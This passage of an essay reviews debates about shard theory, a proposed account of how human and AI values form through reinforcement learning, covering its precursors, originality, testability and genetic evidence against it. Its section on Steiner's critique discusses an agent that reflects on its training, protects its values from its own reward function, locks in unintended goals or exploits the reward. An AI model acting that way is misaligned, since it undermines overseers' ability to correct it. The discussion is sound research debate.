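Here I is the set of situations in which the agent may start the option. The policy π chooses the agent's actions while the option runs, and β gives, for each situation the agent reaches, the probability that the option ends there. In the paper's example, the agent moves around four rooms connected by doorways. One option is to go to a particular doorway. The agent can start it anywhere in the room, the policy takes the agent to the doorway by a short route, and the option ends on arrival. A higher-level policy, which also learns from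 reward, decides which option to start next.

The set I, much like the "context" in shard theory, determines when a learned routine can affect behaviour. But an option has sole control of the agent while it runs, whereas several shards can influence one decision. Sutton, Precup and Singh also had a different goal, which was to help agents learn and plan faster by thinking in larger steps. They did not claim that an agent would come to care about doorways. The reader was guessing that Pope or Turner had this literature in mind when they used the word "option".

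The closest match to shard theory's "bidding" is an account of how the lamprey decides what to do, which a commenter quoted from *The Hungry Brain*, a book by the neuroscientist Stephan Guyenet. One region of the lamprey's brain specialises in fleeing predators, another in tracking prey, and another in attaching to a rock. Each sends a bid to the striatum, part of a group of structures called the basal ganglia, and bids more strongly when the situation suits its behaviour. The basal ganglia suppress every behaviour by default and release only the one with the strongest bid. In mammals, the region that makes the bids has evolved into the cerebral cortex.

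The commenter thought that Pope and Turner might have rediscovered this independently, and that the agreement made shard theory more likely to be true. The agreement would be much weaker evidence if they had started from the same neuroscience. In *An ML Interpretation of Shard Theory* (2022), Beren Millidge, who has a background in RL and the computational neuroscience of decisions, suspected that the basal ganglia had been one of Pope and Turner's inspirations.

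The two kinds of bidding differ slightly. The lamprey's regions bid for behaviours, and the strongest bid wins outright. Pope and Turner's shards bid for and against plans, which allows compromise. Suppose that a baby's juice-shard gives 2 points to a plan for getting juice and nothing to a plan for joining an adult, while her social shard does the reverse. Each shard gives 1.5 points to carrying the juice over to the adult. If the bids are added, this compromise wins with 3 points, although each shard bids more for another plan. The proponents did not specify a rule for combining bids, so the example shows only what bidding for plans makes possible.

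Millidge found the evidence from the brain suggestive but mixed. The basal ganglia have opposed pathways that excite and inhibit particular actions, which looks like competition between shards. People also need effort to suppress rival responses, as in the Stroop task, where the urge to read a colour word interferes with naming the different colour of its ink. But the basal ganglia mostly select an action and leave other regions to carry it out, and Millidge knew of no equally strong competition in the motor cortex. He added that a mixture of quick habits and slower deliberation could produce the same behaviour without shards.

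### Habit, instinct and prediction

Millidge also remarked that much of shard theory, like much of RL, seemed to be people "reinventing behaviourism", this time by programming agents for which it is true. Behaviourists explained animals' behaviour by the rewards and punishments that had followed it in the past. In their account, animals did not aim at reward either, but repeated the behaviour it had strengthened.

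A commenter who defended shard theory answered that behaviourists ignore what happens inside the head. On the defender's account, if you touched a hot stove while convinced that you were riding a bicycle, the pain would put you off cycling, because the brain weakens whatever thoughts seem responsible. A strict behaviourist would expect you to avoid stoves. The defender acknowledged that "radical behaviourism", which counts thoughts as behaviour, comes closer to shard theory.

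That defence worked only against part of the tradition. Another commenter brought up *Don't Shoot the Dog*, a training manual by Karen Pryor that draws on behaviourist research but also considers what the animal has understood. Pryor describes a mare that knew a click meant grain and had something to do with her ears, so she tried different ear positions until she found the right one, with both pricked forward. Pryor also describes an experiment in which trainers rewarded dolphins only for behaviour the trainers had not seen before, and the dolphins began to invent tricks. The defender had called behaviourism obviously false "after reading a few minutes about it", and Kulveit was complaining about this sort of engagement with older work.

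The proponents did better at crediting Steven Byrnes. He divides the brain into a large learning subsystem, which starts out knowing almost nothing, and a smaller, largely hard-wired steering subsystem, which supplies rewards and basic reactions. The September post refers readers to Byrnes's account of learning "from scratch" for the assumption that the cortex starts out mostly random, and Udell thanked him for comments on the overview. Chan thought shard theory differed from Byrnes's account because Byrnes included hard-wired social instincts and complicated drives such as disgust in the steering subsystem.

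Byrnes said this was a confusion. He more or less agreed that the genome can specify only the rewards, the learning algorithms and a few reactions to stimuli. He divided disgust into an innate reaction with its own facial movements, a learned concept that varies between cultures, and a set of learned triggers, such as the thought of licking one's armpit. A bad smell can also trigger the reaction without learning, because the hard-wired circuits receive smells and tastes directly. As for obeying authority, he thought some simple innate reactions probably lay behind status hierarchies, but a child could also learn from ordinary experience to stay out of the way of someone who hits. The exchange leaves little apparent disagreement about how the brain is built, though Byrnes gives more attention to the innate rewards, and Pope and Turner give more to what people learn from them.

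Kulveit thought shard theory had mostly repeated ideas from predictive processing. As CHAI reported, Pope and Turner openly started from that tradition, and the September post recommends Jeff Hawkins's book *On Intelligence* on the brain as a predictor. But they took only part of it. In active inference, a version developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, prediction explains action as well as perception. For example, an animal expects its body to be warm, and when it is cold it can correct the error by moving into the sun. Its goals are thus a kind of optimistic prediction that persists even when it is wrong. Kulveit thinks that some of these predictions concern signals from inside the body, such as temperature and glucose, which animals evolved to control long before they had a cortex. Pope and Turner instead treat prediction and reward as separate kinds of learning.

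Kulveit was comparing shard theory partly with his own work. In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, written several years before the shard posts, he had combined predictive processing with multi-agent models of the mind and asked what followed for alignment. He strongly endorsed the September post's attempt to work out the anatomy of human values, and said that his own post had not suited opinion on LessWrong at the time. A commenter had raised a similar objection to his post, doubting that predictive processing pointed to any new problem about inferring what an agent values, because ordinary decision theory already had such a problem. In Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's version of that theory, different combinations of beliefs and desires can fit the same preferences.

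The table sets out the comparison, and its last column shows how each connection came up. This distinguishes resemblances that readers noticed from influences that the proponents acknowledged.

| Earlier work | What matches | What differs | How the connection came up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky's society of mind | Competing parts, built from simpler parts | Minsky wanted many mechanisms, not one learning story | Ngo pointed it out |
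| Sotala's subagents | Bids, habits, inactivity outside certain situations | Shards must be learned and may share one model of the world | Sotala pointed it out |
| Options in RL | Learned routines tied to situations | One option at a time has control, as a means to reward | A reader assumed a debt |
| Basal ganglia | Competing bids | One behaviour wins outright | A reader noticed it; Millidge suspected an influence |
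| Behaviourism | Reward strengthens what came before | Shard theorists look at thoughts inside the head | Millidge pointed it out |
| Byrnes's learning and steering | Learning from scratch under innate rewards | Mainly emphasis | The proponents cited him |
| Predictive processing | The brain learns by predicting | Shard theorists treat reward separately | The proponents started from it |

### Heuristics that build on each other

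Turner answered Ngo's charge of reframing by distinguishing his view from the default one, which he had always taken to mean an "ensemble of shallow statistical functions". He had in mind "interlocking heuristics from which intelligence is gradually constructed", and he cared about how those heuristics develop as well as what they become.

In the story of the baby and the juice, the heuristics build on one another, whereas each rule in a shallow ensemble contributes to the decision independently. The baby's habit of turning round is useful only because it triggers her older habit of grabbing, and her planning draws on both. Someone who believed only that the baby had a collection of heuristics would have no reason to expect them to form in that order or to produce a planner.

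Millidge's translation into machine-learning terms also suggests that the proponents were claiming more than Ngo allowed. He read them as claiming that training tends to produce loosely connected circuits, each favouring some behaviour that has earned reward, and that these circuits compete to control the output. A network could instead be so interconnected that every reward slightly adjusts all of it. Or it could devote most of its computation to interpreting its input, so that any separate parts would represent competing interpretations rather than competing behaviours. The phrase "a set of heuristics" does not rule out either possibility.

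But Turner's answer dealt less well with the second half of Ngo's criticism. Ngo thought there was a useful idea nearby, that simple heuristics combine into parts that are more like agents at each higher level. Ordinary concern for other people, for example, can grow into a commitment to utilitarianism, the view that one should always do whatever produces the most welfare overall. He believed that the proponents neglected this process because they were so determined to reject the picture of a perfectly rational maximiser. According to an estimate in the September post, most shards optimise only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat does.

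Another participant raised the same problem more gently. This person thought shard theory improved on both the bag of heuristics and the rational agent, but that it began with rules like "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it" and ended with shards that negotiate, with little explanation of the steps between. The theory therefore still had to explain how heuristics become agents, now within a single mind. Turner replied that he had written about the question once in some detail and was trying to write out how planning by shards might work, but he agreed that the gap was substantial. He had offered the gradual construction of intelligence as the difference from the default view, so his best claim to originality against Ngo rested on the least complete part of his account.

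### Which claims were new

Chan's nine theses make Kulveit's verdict easier to check, because Chan tried to say what was novel in each. For several of them, most researchers already accepted a weak form but not a strong one.

By 2022, it was widely accepted that a trained agent need not pursue its reward. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had written about the problem in 2019, and experiments such as the one with CoinRun had shown it happening. Shard theorists went further and expected the gap between reward and the agent's aims to be so large and regular that it would be a mistake to think of the agent as maximising reward at all.

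The idea that the order of experience affects what an agent learns was not new either. Chan describes an agent that estimates how good each action is, starts with estimates that are too low, and always takes the action with the highest estimate. The first route that earns a reward will look better than every untried route, so the agent will follow it for ever. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues had also found that copies of the language model BERT generalised differently when they trained it further with different random seeds and a different order of examples. Shard theorists added that values would depend heavily on such accidents under almost all current RL methods. Some of them also said that two very different kinds of network would end up with similar values if given the same data in the same order. Chan called that very controversial, because many researchers design networks so that their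 structure favours more human-like learning.

The clearest candidate for a new claim about AI is the one behind Chan's eighth thesis, that developers could get two problems, a flawed reward and an agent that does not pursue it, to cancel out. The genome argument may also be new, as a claim about humans. Yudkowsky had already written in 2007 that evolution could not build the concept of fitness into a brain, but Turner extended the point to family, death, status and almost everything else that people care about.

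Kulveit was therefore largely right about which parts of shard theory were original. Its uncontroversial claims were mostly old, and most of the new ones were disputed. A worthwhile research programme can be expected to make some risky claims, however, and whether these were confused depends on the arguments and evidence for each.

It is harder to judge whether the combination was new. Sotala had already combined bids, habits and reinforcement, and Byrnes had combined innate rewards with a brain that learns from scratch. Pope and Turner put these ideas together in one account of development, from a reflex to a planner to a person whose values bargain with each other. That account was their own, but it was a modest step beyond Sotala's posts.

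Applying an account of human values to alignment was not new either. Kulveit's earlier post had done so, but it mostly concerned value learning, in which a machine works out what people want, and the problems a divided mind would cause for it. Byrnes came closer to shard theory in a series he finished in May 2022, two months before the shard posts began. He considered building an AI with something like human social instincts so that it would grow up to care about people. His plan required researchers to find out which innate rewards produce those instincts. Turner hoped that developers could get good values from rewards quite unlike the human ones, as long as they understood what each reward would strengthen. Chan praised this attempt as a novel approach to alignment in the same post in which he recorded reservations about all nine theses.

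### The cost of a separate vocabulary

Readers' reactions give some support to Kulveit's complaint about terminology. Millidge had the training to follow the argument but still found shard theory "slightly esoteric and confusing" until he had translated it into terms he knew. He resolved his confusion about reward by recalling the distinction between working out the best action afresh each time and storing responses that have worked before. Chan had written a careful summary without realising how much of it Sotala had anticipated. Chan recognised that the group knew the machine-learning literature, and suggested that it engage more with psychology, neuroscience and genetics, or publish its findings if it had already done so.

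The older words also had problems. "Subagent" suggests a small person with a plan, which the September post was written to avoid. Chan thought it odd to call a habit an agent, and Sotala agreed. Sotala had gradually shifted to "subsystems" and "parts" as his series went on, and said he might have renamed the series if he had thought of something better. There was room for a word that covered both a reflex and a settled commitment without implying that either could think.

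Some of the vocabulary was already familiar. "Credit assignment" and "self-supervised learning" are standard terms, and both Sotala and Guyenet had used "bid" in nearly the same sense. The trouble was mostly with "shard" itself. A student who searches for it will find mainly posts by people who had already read the sequence, and will miss the decades of experiments and mathematics that a search for "action selection" or "hierarchical reinforcement learning" would turn up. Kulveit suspected that people on LessWrong got more credit for a new name than for a pointer to old research, but a paragraph listing the nearest existing terms would have removed much of the difficulty.

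## The objection that shard theory makes no testable claims

Ngo's complaint that shard theory is "not a theory, or even a hypothesis" was about testability as well as originality. Other readers made similar complaints for different reasons. Some thought the name covered too many things to test at once. Others could not find out what a shard was, or suspected that anyone could invent shards to explain behaviour after the fact. Ngo was more troubled that shard theory did not explain how simple habits turn into agents. People could agree on a clearer name and still lack a definition of a shard, and with a definition they would still not know which behaviour to expect.

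### What the name covers

Jacy Reese Anthis read several of the posts and found the details interesting, but could not see the big picture. To him a "theory" was a generalisation from data that could turn out to be false, and that its authors could put in a sentence, a list or an equation near the start of a paper. With help from another reader, he divided shard theory into four parts:

- a hunch that the brain holds useful evidence about alignment
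- a question in two halves, asking how the brain ensures alignment with its own values and how designers could use the answer to align an AI with theirs
- a theory of human values, still incomplete, that answers the first half
- insights for AI designers, which answer the second half

Pope and Turner's three assumptions about the brain are part of the theory in this scheme, and Turner's essays on reward and the genome supply insights. Anthis noticed that neither essay uses the word "shard", and thought the September post would lose little if "value" replaced "shard". He concluded that the proponents were mostly developing a language in which someone could later state a theory. He compared this to the work of Donald Rubin and Judea Pearl, who each devised a notation that let other researchers state causal claims clearly enough to refute them. He suggested that "Brain-Inspired Alignment" might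 be a clearer label until shards became more central to the research.

Anthis had taken a passage in the September post to mean that shard theory included nothing about AI alignment. Turner corrected him, saying that there was a shard theory of human values and a shard theory of AI, and that the second covered how values form in deep learning. When Anthis asked which one "shard theory" referred to, Turner answered that it depended on the sentence. "I'm working on shard theory today" would mean the AI version, "the shard theory posts" would mean both, and "shard theory predicts that humans do X" would mean the human one. He admitted that this was still somewhat ambiguous.

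Lang later wrote that Turner had said calling shard theory a "theory" may have been a mistake. The remark comes from Turner's reply to Anthis. Turner said that he and Pope had chosen the word "shard" with care, but that calling "the present version" shard theory may have been a mistake, partly for the reasons Anthis gave. He added that the work had not reached the stage of precise predictions, though he thought it already made some informal ones. Lang left out both qualifications. Turner conceded that the name may have been premature, but he did not concede that the ideas were untestable.

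Lang's own remedy was to separate the claims that don't use the concept of shards from those that do, and to say how far he agreed with each. The last column of the table, which is not his, lists for each claim an observation, if one exists, that would count against it.

| Claim | Uses shards? | Lang's view | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People get most of their complex values by learning within their lifetimes | No | Tentatively agreed | Complex values that appear without any relevant experience |
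| Alignment researchers should study how people get their values | No | Agreed | Nothing directly, as it is advice |
| The whole course of training shapes an RL agent's behaviour, not just the reward function | No | Agreed | Agents with the same reward function that behave alike however they were trained |
| Reward is a tool for shaping agents, so the division into inner and outer alignment is unhelpful | No | Unsure | Nothing directly, as it is advice |
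| RL produces "actors, not graders" | No | Unsure | Trained agents that look for whatever their own evaluator scores highest |
| Advanced AI may not reason purely about outcomes | No | Unsure what it meant | Unclear until someone states it fully |
| Shards are computations that certain contexts activate and that helped to bring reward in the past | Yes | Tentatively agreed | Very little in trained networks, where it is mostly a definition |
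| Shards are idle most of the time and influence decisions largely independently | Yes | Unsure | Networks in which nearly everything that affects choices is always active |
| Shards use a model of the world to settle on coherent plans together | Yes | Unsure | A single planner that serves one aim in every situation |
| Shards may eventually agree on one utility function | Yes | Unsure | No single case, because of the "may" |

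Lang fully agreed with only two claims, neither of which mentions shards. He leaned towards agreeing with only one of the four claims that do, and he called that one "less of a claim and more of a definition".

Separating the claims also made some of them precise enough to correct. Lang had doubted the claim about actors and graders because some game-playing programs, such as MuZero, seem to search for moves that they predict will have a high value. A commenter pointed out that the claim has two readings. The first is that no part of the agent lists plans while another part grades them, which would make MuZero a counterexample. The second is that the agent's plans are not about the grader, whereas a student's plans might be about pleasing the examiner. Turner had told the commenter that he intended only the second. Lang seems to have replied that he had misunderstood and now basically agreed.

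### What counts as a shard

Lang could predict little from his definition of a shard. Policy-gradient methods train an agent by using reward to strengthen the computations that came before it, so calling some of those computations shards only names them. "Definitions do not constitute theorems", he wrote. Applying the same definition to a person does make a real claim, because nobody knows for certain that brains learn this way.

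The definition also doesn't specify where one shard ends and the next begins. Suppose a child likes both juice and ice cream. If a single shard for sweet things produces both preferences, getting sick after drinking juice should also put her off ice cream, but it need not if the preferences come from separate shards. Pope and Turner group together tendencies that similar rewards built up, but they do not say how similar the rewards must be. Even ten learned tendencies can be sorted into groups in 115,975 ways. Chan had found no precise definition, and neither he nor Lang could point to a procedure for listing a trained network's shards.

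Pope had said that values affect both which plans occur to people and how people rank them. When Filan asked him on AXRP whether a single shard could do both, Pope said that to have an opinion would be "overstepping my epistemic grounding". There might be specialised shards for each job, or two versions of the same shard, and he saw no evidence for preferring one description. Two researchers could therefore count different numbers of shards in the same person without either of them making a mistake.

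Even the phrase about helping to bring reward is less clear than it looks. Many RL systems have a second component, called a critic, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its present situation. After each action, the learning algorithm computes:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, V(s) is the critic's estimate for the old situation, and V(s′) is its estimate for the new one. γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. If δ is positive, the algorithm makes the action more likely. Suppose no reward arrives, γ is 1, and the estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Then δ is 0.4, and training makes the action more likely even without a reward. If the estimate of 0.6 was a mistake, the action may never have helped the agent get any reward.

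Lang mentioned this complication but kept it out of his main definition. A commenter thought it mattered more, because what an agent comes to care about may depend on whether training steers it towards reward or towards a rise in its own estimates. The two versions of the definition would pick out different shards in the same network.

Lang also described a more exact version of the idea, in which each active shard gives every action a score and the network adds the scores up:

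P(a | s) ∝ exp(b₁(a, s) + b₂(a, s) + …)

P(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s, and each b is one shard's score for that action. Finding that a network adds up scores would be little evidence for shards, because the last layer of an ordinary policy network already adds up contributions from many units. A researcher would need to find parts that contribute almost nothing in most situations and that keep working as before when someone disables one of the others. Lang did not know whether networks have such parts, and he wanted researchers to look inside some to find out.

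A young research programme can make progress even if its central concept is vague. Geneticists worked with genes for decades before anyone knew what they were made of, but they could test their ideas by crossing two pea plants, counting the offspring of each kind and comparing the counts with a predicted ratio. In 2022 shard theorists had no comparable test for their claims about shards.

### Explaining behaviour after the event

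A newcomer to LessWrong asked under the September post whether the theory made any falsifiable predictions, for example for experiments on bias or moral decisions. A commenter, apparently one of the post's authors, replied that "the theory is best falsified via its assumptions". The post's reasoning would fail if the brain did not do reinforcement learning. Shards would probably explain little about human values if "evolved modularity", the view that natural selection built the mind out of many specialised mechanisms, were broadly true. The commenter added that the theory as a whole was hard to test experimentally because a person's present shards depend sensitively on past rewards, and a suitable history could produce almost any arrangement of values. The theory did not rule out wide ranges of values, and the commenter thought that it shouldn't, since people's values vary so much.

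This answer offers a way to undermine the argument for shards, but no way to test whether shards exist. The brain could do reinforcement learning without forming anything that deserves to be called a shard. In a separate discussion of heritability, a reply that also seems to come from one of the authors called the assumption of a mostly random cortex "not essential to the mechanistic analysis", though important for what people can teach us about alignment. Evolved modularity is close to the opposite of that assumption, so even if a critic established it, proponents might be able to drop the assumption and keep the claim that shards exist.

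Turner made a stronger claim in a comment on Udell's overview: shard theory does constrain what one should expect, because nobody can say "a shard made me do it" about just anything. A shard becomes active in situations like those in which reward strengthened it. In well-known experiments, an authoritative man in a lab coat got people to obey cruel orders. Turner argued that the man activated tendencies to defer and to avoid social friction, which reward had strengthened in similar situations. It would be surprising under the theory if ordinary people became especially deferential around chihuahuas. Turner expected readers to find this obvious, but replied that it still has to be explained.

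The chihuahua example does rule something out, but most rival theories rule it out too. A behaviourist would expect people to defer where deference had been rewarded, and a proponent of evolved modules would say that our ancestors gained nothing by obeying small dogs. To distinguish shard theory from evolved modularity, an experimenter would need people whose upbringing had taught them to defer to something that no ancestor obeyed. Even then, a behaviourist would make the same prediction as a shard theorist.

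When Filan asked Pope for falsifiable predictions in 2023, Pope gave a similar example. The September post considers a hypothetical anxiety around very tall sunflowers and finds no innate reward that could have produced it. People do not in fact have this anxiety. Pope called this "a retrodiction instead of a prediction", and said that most of what he considered the theory's successes were things already known about people. He also counted it a success that AI developers had arrived at a mixture of prediction and RL much like the brain's, and that language models' behaviour depends so much on context.

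He did commit to some predictions about AI, including that developers would not find a qualitatively better way of learning than self-supervised learning combined with RL. But he also expected that if somebody invented a system with no explicit training objective, a sufficiently intelligent observer would recognise it as equivalent to deep learning with a hidden objective. With that qualification, it is hard to see what discovery could refute the prediction.

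Pope also predicted that machine-learning systems would not come to pursue roughly the same thing in every context. He allowed that someone might build such a system, but thought it would be useless, like a chatbot that turned every conversation to wedding parties. Filan objected that the chatbot would need a lot of flexibility to keep finding its way back to weddings. Pope replied that this had more or less happened. A language model that developers had trained too hard to produce positive sentiment would bring up wedding parties, and when it couldn't get there from the current topic, it ended the document and began a new one about a wedding. The prediction is interesting because it could plausibly fail, but the exception for useless systems leaves room to dispute any counterexample.

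Pope claimed much less about whether AI would turn out well. He said that shard theory could not rule out evil, because some people are evil and a theory that excluded them would be wrong about people. He concluded from the theory that prediction plus RL can produce good values. His further optimism came from other evidence about deep learning.

### A child refuses juice

A single piece of behaviour illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a father offers his three-year-old daughter a cup of juice and she refuses it. Pope and Turner's account allows at least six explanations for her refusal.

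| Explanation | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Her juice-shard is idle | She is not hungry, or the setting is unlike those in which she has enjoyed juice |
| Another shard outbids it | She is in the middle of a game that past reward has made attractive |
| Her juice-shard has weakened | Juice recently made her sick |
| Refusing has earned reward of its own | Her parents have laughed when she said no |
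| A broader commitment overrides it | She wants to be a big girl, and big girls drink water |
| An innate circuit has changed what appeals to her | Something in her bodily state has made sweetness unpleasant |

The sixth explanation needs no history of reward, which may seem like cheating, but Pope accepts innate circuits of this kind because of an experiment on rats. Experimenters sprayed very salty water into the rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. The experimenters then injected them with a compound that imitates severe salt deprivation. The rats went straight to the sprayer to get salt, although every experience they'd had of it was unpleasant. Filan suggested that reward simply strengthening behaviour could not explain this. Pope's explanation was that the genome sets up a predictor for the taste of salt, the rat learns which objects the predictor responds to, and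 an innate rule makes those objects attractive when the body lacks salt.

If the girl had accepted the juice, shard theory would have explained her choice even more easily. Someone who knows nothing of her past therefore can't test the theory by watching whether she accepts or refuses.

Suppose her father has kept a record. On 200 afternoons in the past year, he offered her the same juice in the same kitchen when she was hungry, and she drank it with obvious pleasure every time. It has never made her sick, and nobody has laughed at a refusal or told her that juice is for babies. Today there is no game or visitor to distract her, and a doctor has found nothing wrong with her. Together, these facts rule out all six explanations. If she refuses the juice today and for the rest of the week, that counts against the account.

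How heavily a child's refusal counts as evidence depends on what the record led a shard theorist to expect. Suppose the theorist put the chance of a refusal at 5%, while someone else put it at 50%, thinking that three-year-olds go through a phase of refusing things whatever has followed in the past. One refusal then favours the second view by ten to one. Without the record, the shard theorist would have had no reason to say 5% rather than 50%, and the refusal would have favoured neither view.

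No parent keeps such a record, and even a complete diary would miss the girl's private thoughts. Pope told Filan that people also learn to assess their own thoughts, and that these assessments act as rewards nobody else can see. He said this was one of the things that make people annoying to study. A shard theorist could always suppose that the girl had privately come to dislike the idea of juice. To keep the test fair, the theorist would have to say in advance which private thoughts were likely and what signs they would leave.

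The problem is much smaller with an artificial agent, because its developers can log every reward, repeat the training and put the agent in situations it has never met. Turner's informal prediction to Anthis was about such an agent, which starts on the left of a maze with a red exit somewhere in the right half. He expected training to produce an agent with one part that favours going right and another that favours red things, rather than one that just searches for the exit in every situation. The agent would go right when it could see nothing red, go to a red square when it could see one, and do both competently. An agent that competently pursued a single aim throughout would count against the prediction. Turner meant this example as an illustration, but his group did register predictions before studying a real maze-solving network.

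Lang found that the definition of a shard led to more predictions about people than about policy-gradient agents. This is true of the definition, because with a trained network nobody needs to test whether reward strengthened what came before it. But we still don't know, for people or networks, whether the strengthened parts are separate and whether they activate only in particular situations. Networks are far better for testing these questions.

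### From habits to negotiators

Ngo's demand for an account of how heuristics combine into agents raises a different difficulty for testing. Another participant, apparently the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, made the same point more gently. He said the mystery about advanced AI had always been how "a crappy bag of heuristics" turns into a frightening rational agent, and he thought shard theory had reproduced that mystery in miniature, which he called "Progress, I guess".

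Shard theory leads to opposite expectations for the early and late stages of an agent's development. An agent made of simple, situational habits should behave inconsistently from one context to another. But in Lang's account of Turner's plan for an AI that cares about diamonds, the shards eventually come to understand one another and reach what Lang calls a "values handshake", dividing the future according to their chances in an open fight. From then on, the AI acts like a coherent maximiser of one utility function. Without a prediction of when this change happens, a shard theorist can explain an inconsistent agent as an early one and a consistent agent as a late one.

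Pope does not seem to expect the same outcome. He told Filan that he used to think shards would make every trade that benefited them all, but had come to doubt it. To weigh the shards properly, an agent would have to predict every situation it would meet, and the number of possible situations grows exponentially. For example, 30 features that could each be present or absent would give more than a billion possible situations. Pope expected values to remain more like coalitions that have negotiated a settlement than like one final objective. Two people who put their names to the same statement of the theory thus gave different accounts of what an advanced agent would be like, so evidence for either outcome would have agreed with one of those accounts.

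Lang began to describe the intermediate stage of this development, picturing an agent's learned behaviour as a forest. The trunk of each tree is an action that has led directly to reward, and the branches are actions that lead to situations nearer the trunk. When training strengthens an action in a situation that belongs to no tree yet, a new twig grows. After enough growth, the agent can reach its reward from a long way off, and it looks as if it is planning. Lang wondered whether an agent that had become good at planning for a few outcomes might then unlearn its old habits as useless. It would then care about fewer things as it became more capable, and a small change in any of them could greatly alter its behaviour. Developers could check this by counting how many separate influences survive as training continues, but they would first need a way to count them.

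Turner admitted the gap. He said that he had unpublished models, and that an applicant to work with him had proposed a way to study how negotiations between shards are settled. But he got stuck and burned out before he could write anything beyond the "101-level" material. People told him they had already known all of it, he felt he was failing to convey his intuitions, and he had not yet confirmed that real systems develop several situational shards. Theory began to seem less important to him, and he turned to experiments.

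### Free parameters

The plan for training an AI has a related weakness. In *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* (2023), Charlie Steiner set out how he thought the plan was supposed to work. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict its sensory data, then train an RL agent on top of it, using a carefully chosen series of tasks and a reward that seems to match goodness on those tasks. The agent acquires shards that favor roughly what people think is good. These start as bundles of heuristics but eventually become general enough for the agent to reflect on its own training. The agent then protects its existing values, even from its own reward function.

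Steiner thought nobody knew how to make several of the choices this requires. If the tasks are too simple, the agent will learn habits that have nothing to do with people. If they become difficult too quickly, it will fail, or learn habits that are better than nothing but not what anyone wanted. In his example, a beginner who plays chess only against Stockfish, a very strong program, and gets a reward for each piece captured will learn to grab pieces but never learn to win. Developers must also decide whom the AI should be kind to, over what period, and how to reward its choices in moral dilemmas.

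The timing of the agent's self-reflection would also have to be right, because an agent that begins to reflect on itself too early will lock in simple goals that nobody intended, while one that begins too late will already have found ways to exploit the reward. Steiner saw no way to tell when the right moment had come or to make the agent start reflecting then.

He argued that the plan needed much more work, which is not quite the same as saying that nobody could test it, but the second complaint follows easily from the first. If developers tried the plan and got a bad agent, a defender could always blame the tasks, the reward or the timing. A failure would count against the plan only if its proponents had said beforehand which settings should work.

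Steiner's first title for the post was "Shard theory alignment requires magic". He used "magic" as a reminder that we don't know how to do some of the steps. Turner downvoted the post because of the title, which he called "clickbait-y". He thought most people would take it to mean that shard theory depended on miracles, and that it made it easy to suggest a bold claim and retreat to a modest one when challenged. He proposed a title about free parameters and later passed on some alternatives from ChatGPT. Steiner protested that "magic" saved eleven words, but gave in to what he called peer pressure.

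The objection to the title was reasonable, but it did not address the argument. Turner said he had raised most of the same open questions himself. He disagreed about how worrying they were, because he thought it quite plausible that good values form easily across a wide range of settings. Steiner asked how anyone would learn that. Turner answered that the plan might work even if no one could know that with confidence beforehand, and that he had never claimed to know that it would.

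Steiner accepted the distinction but still thought that pressing ahead would fail. He argued that whether a method is robust depends on which mistakes people are likely to make, and that people who misunderstand a problem make worse mistakes. To illustrate his point about accumulating choices, suppose that developers have an 80% chance of making each choice acceptably, and that the choices are independent. They would have about a 33% chance of getting five choices right, and about an 11% chance of getting ten right.

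Steiner suggested training agents in moderately complicated environments, such as Atari games and simulated robots, varying the series of tasks, and trying to predict how each agent would behave in new situations. Turner replied that he had proposed the same thing the previous July. Such experiments would measure parameters that are now free and produce predictions that could fail.

They had no comparable plan for self-reflection. Another commenter, a self-described big fan of the approach, was more hopeful and mentioned doing experiments that might improve the understanding of reflective agents. The commenter also doubted that values lock in at all, having often changed their own moral views in response to new information. Steiner answered that what comes naturally to a person may not come naturally to an RL agent. He said he would be surprised, and even more interested than he already was,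 if the experiments could predict when an agent would start acting to preserve its own goals.

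## The objection that its claims about people and training are false

In October 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller described shard theory as a falsifiable theory of human values and argued that decades of published research already counted against it. Nate Soares and Thomas Kwa also found the proponents' hopes for training an AI specific enough to criticise point by point.

None of these critics needed a precise definition of a shard. Miller attacked the assumption that the cortex starts out mostly random, and Soares attacked a particular training plan. Lang could therefore be right that the claims about shards predict little, even if Miller or Soares had found something false. Of Chan's nine theses, Miller addressed the ninth, that shard theory is a good model of how people form values. Soares and Kwa mainly addressed the seventh, that developers can reliably shape an agent's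 final values by changing when they give reward, and the eighth, that goal misgeneralization is not a problem for alignment.

### Miller's evidence from behaviour genetics

Miller called shard theory a relatively "Blank Slate" account, in which evolution supplies a few simple drives and experience shapes nearly everything else. He compared it with findings from behaviour genetics, the study of how genetic differences between people relate to differences in their traits. Its main measure is heritability, the share of a trait's variation within a particular population that genetic differences account for, on a scale from 0 to 1.

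Researchers often estimate heritability from twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in one household. If identical twins resemble each other more, the simplest estimate doubles the gap:

h² = 2(r₁ − r₂)

Here h² is heritability, r₁ is the correlation between identical twins and r₂ is the correlation between fraternal twins. Suppose r₁ is 0.45 and r₂ is 0.25 on a political questionnaire. Heritability is then 0.40. Shared family environment accounts for 2 × 0.25 − 0.45, or 0.05 of the variation. The remaining 0.55 comes from unshared experiences and measurement error.

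These numbers are invented, but they give a result close to Miller's figure for political values. The table shows his main figures.

| Traits | Heritability | Evidence Miller cites |
|---|---|---|
| 17,804 human traits, mental and physical | 0.49 on average | A 2015 analysis of 2,748 papers and over 14 million twin pairs |
| Political values | About 0.40 | A 2021 review |
| The "Big Five" personality traits | About 0.40 | A 2015 analysis of 134 studies |
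| Intelligence | About 0.20 in infancy and 0.80 in adulthood | A 2014 review |
| Behaviour in other animals | 0.24 on average | A 2019 analysis of 476 estimates |

In the largest of these analyses, growing up in the same family typically made a negligible difference. Miller also cited studies that found some heritability in food preferences, religiosity, attitudes towards dishonesty and vegetarianism.

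Miller inferred that genes shape values throughout life. He argued that if genes only set up a few crude reward circuits before birth, their influence should fade as experience accumulates. But the heritability of intelligence rises with age, and the heritability of helpful behaviour rises between the ages of two and seven. Some heritable preferences, such as those about mates or investments, appear only in adolescence or later. Brain-imaging studies had also found genetic influences on wiring throughout the cortex, which Miller took to contradict the assumption that the cortex starts out mostly random.

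He objected that Turner's argument about the genome would also imply that evolution could not have designed a heart or a retina. The comparison fails because a heart grows in the same place whatever its owner has learned, whereas Turner was writing about concepts that each brain learns and stores in its own way.
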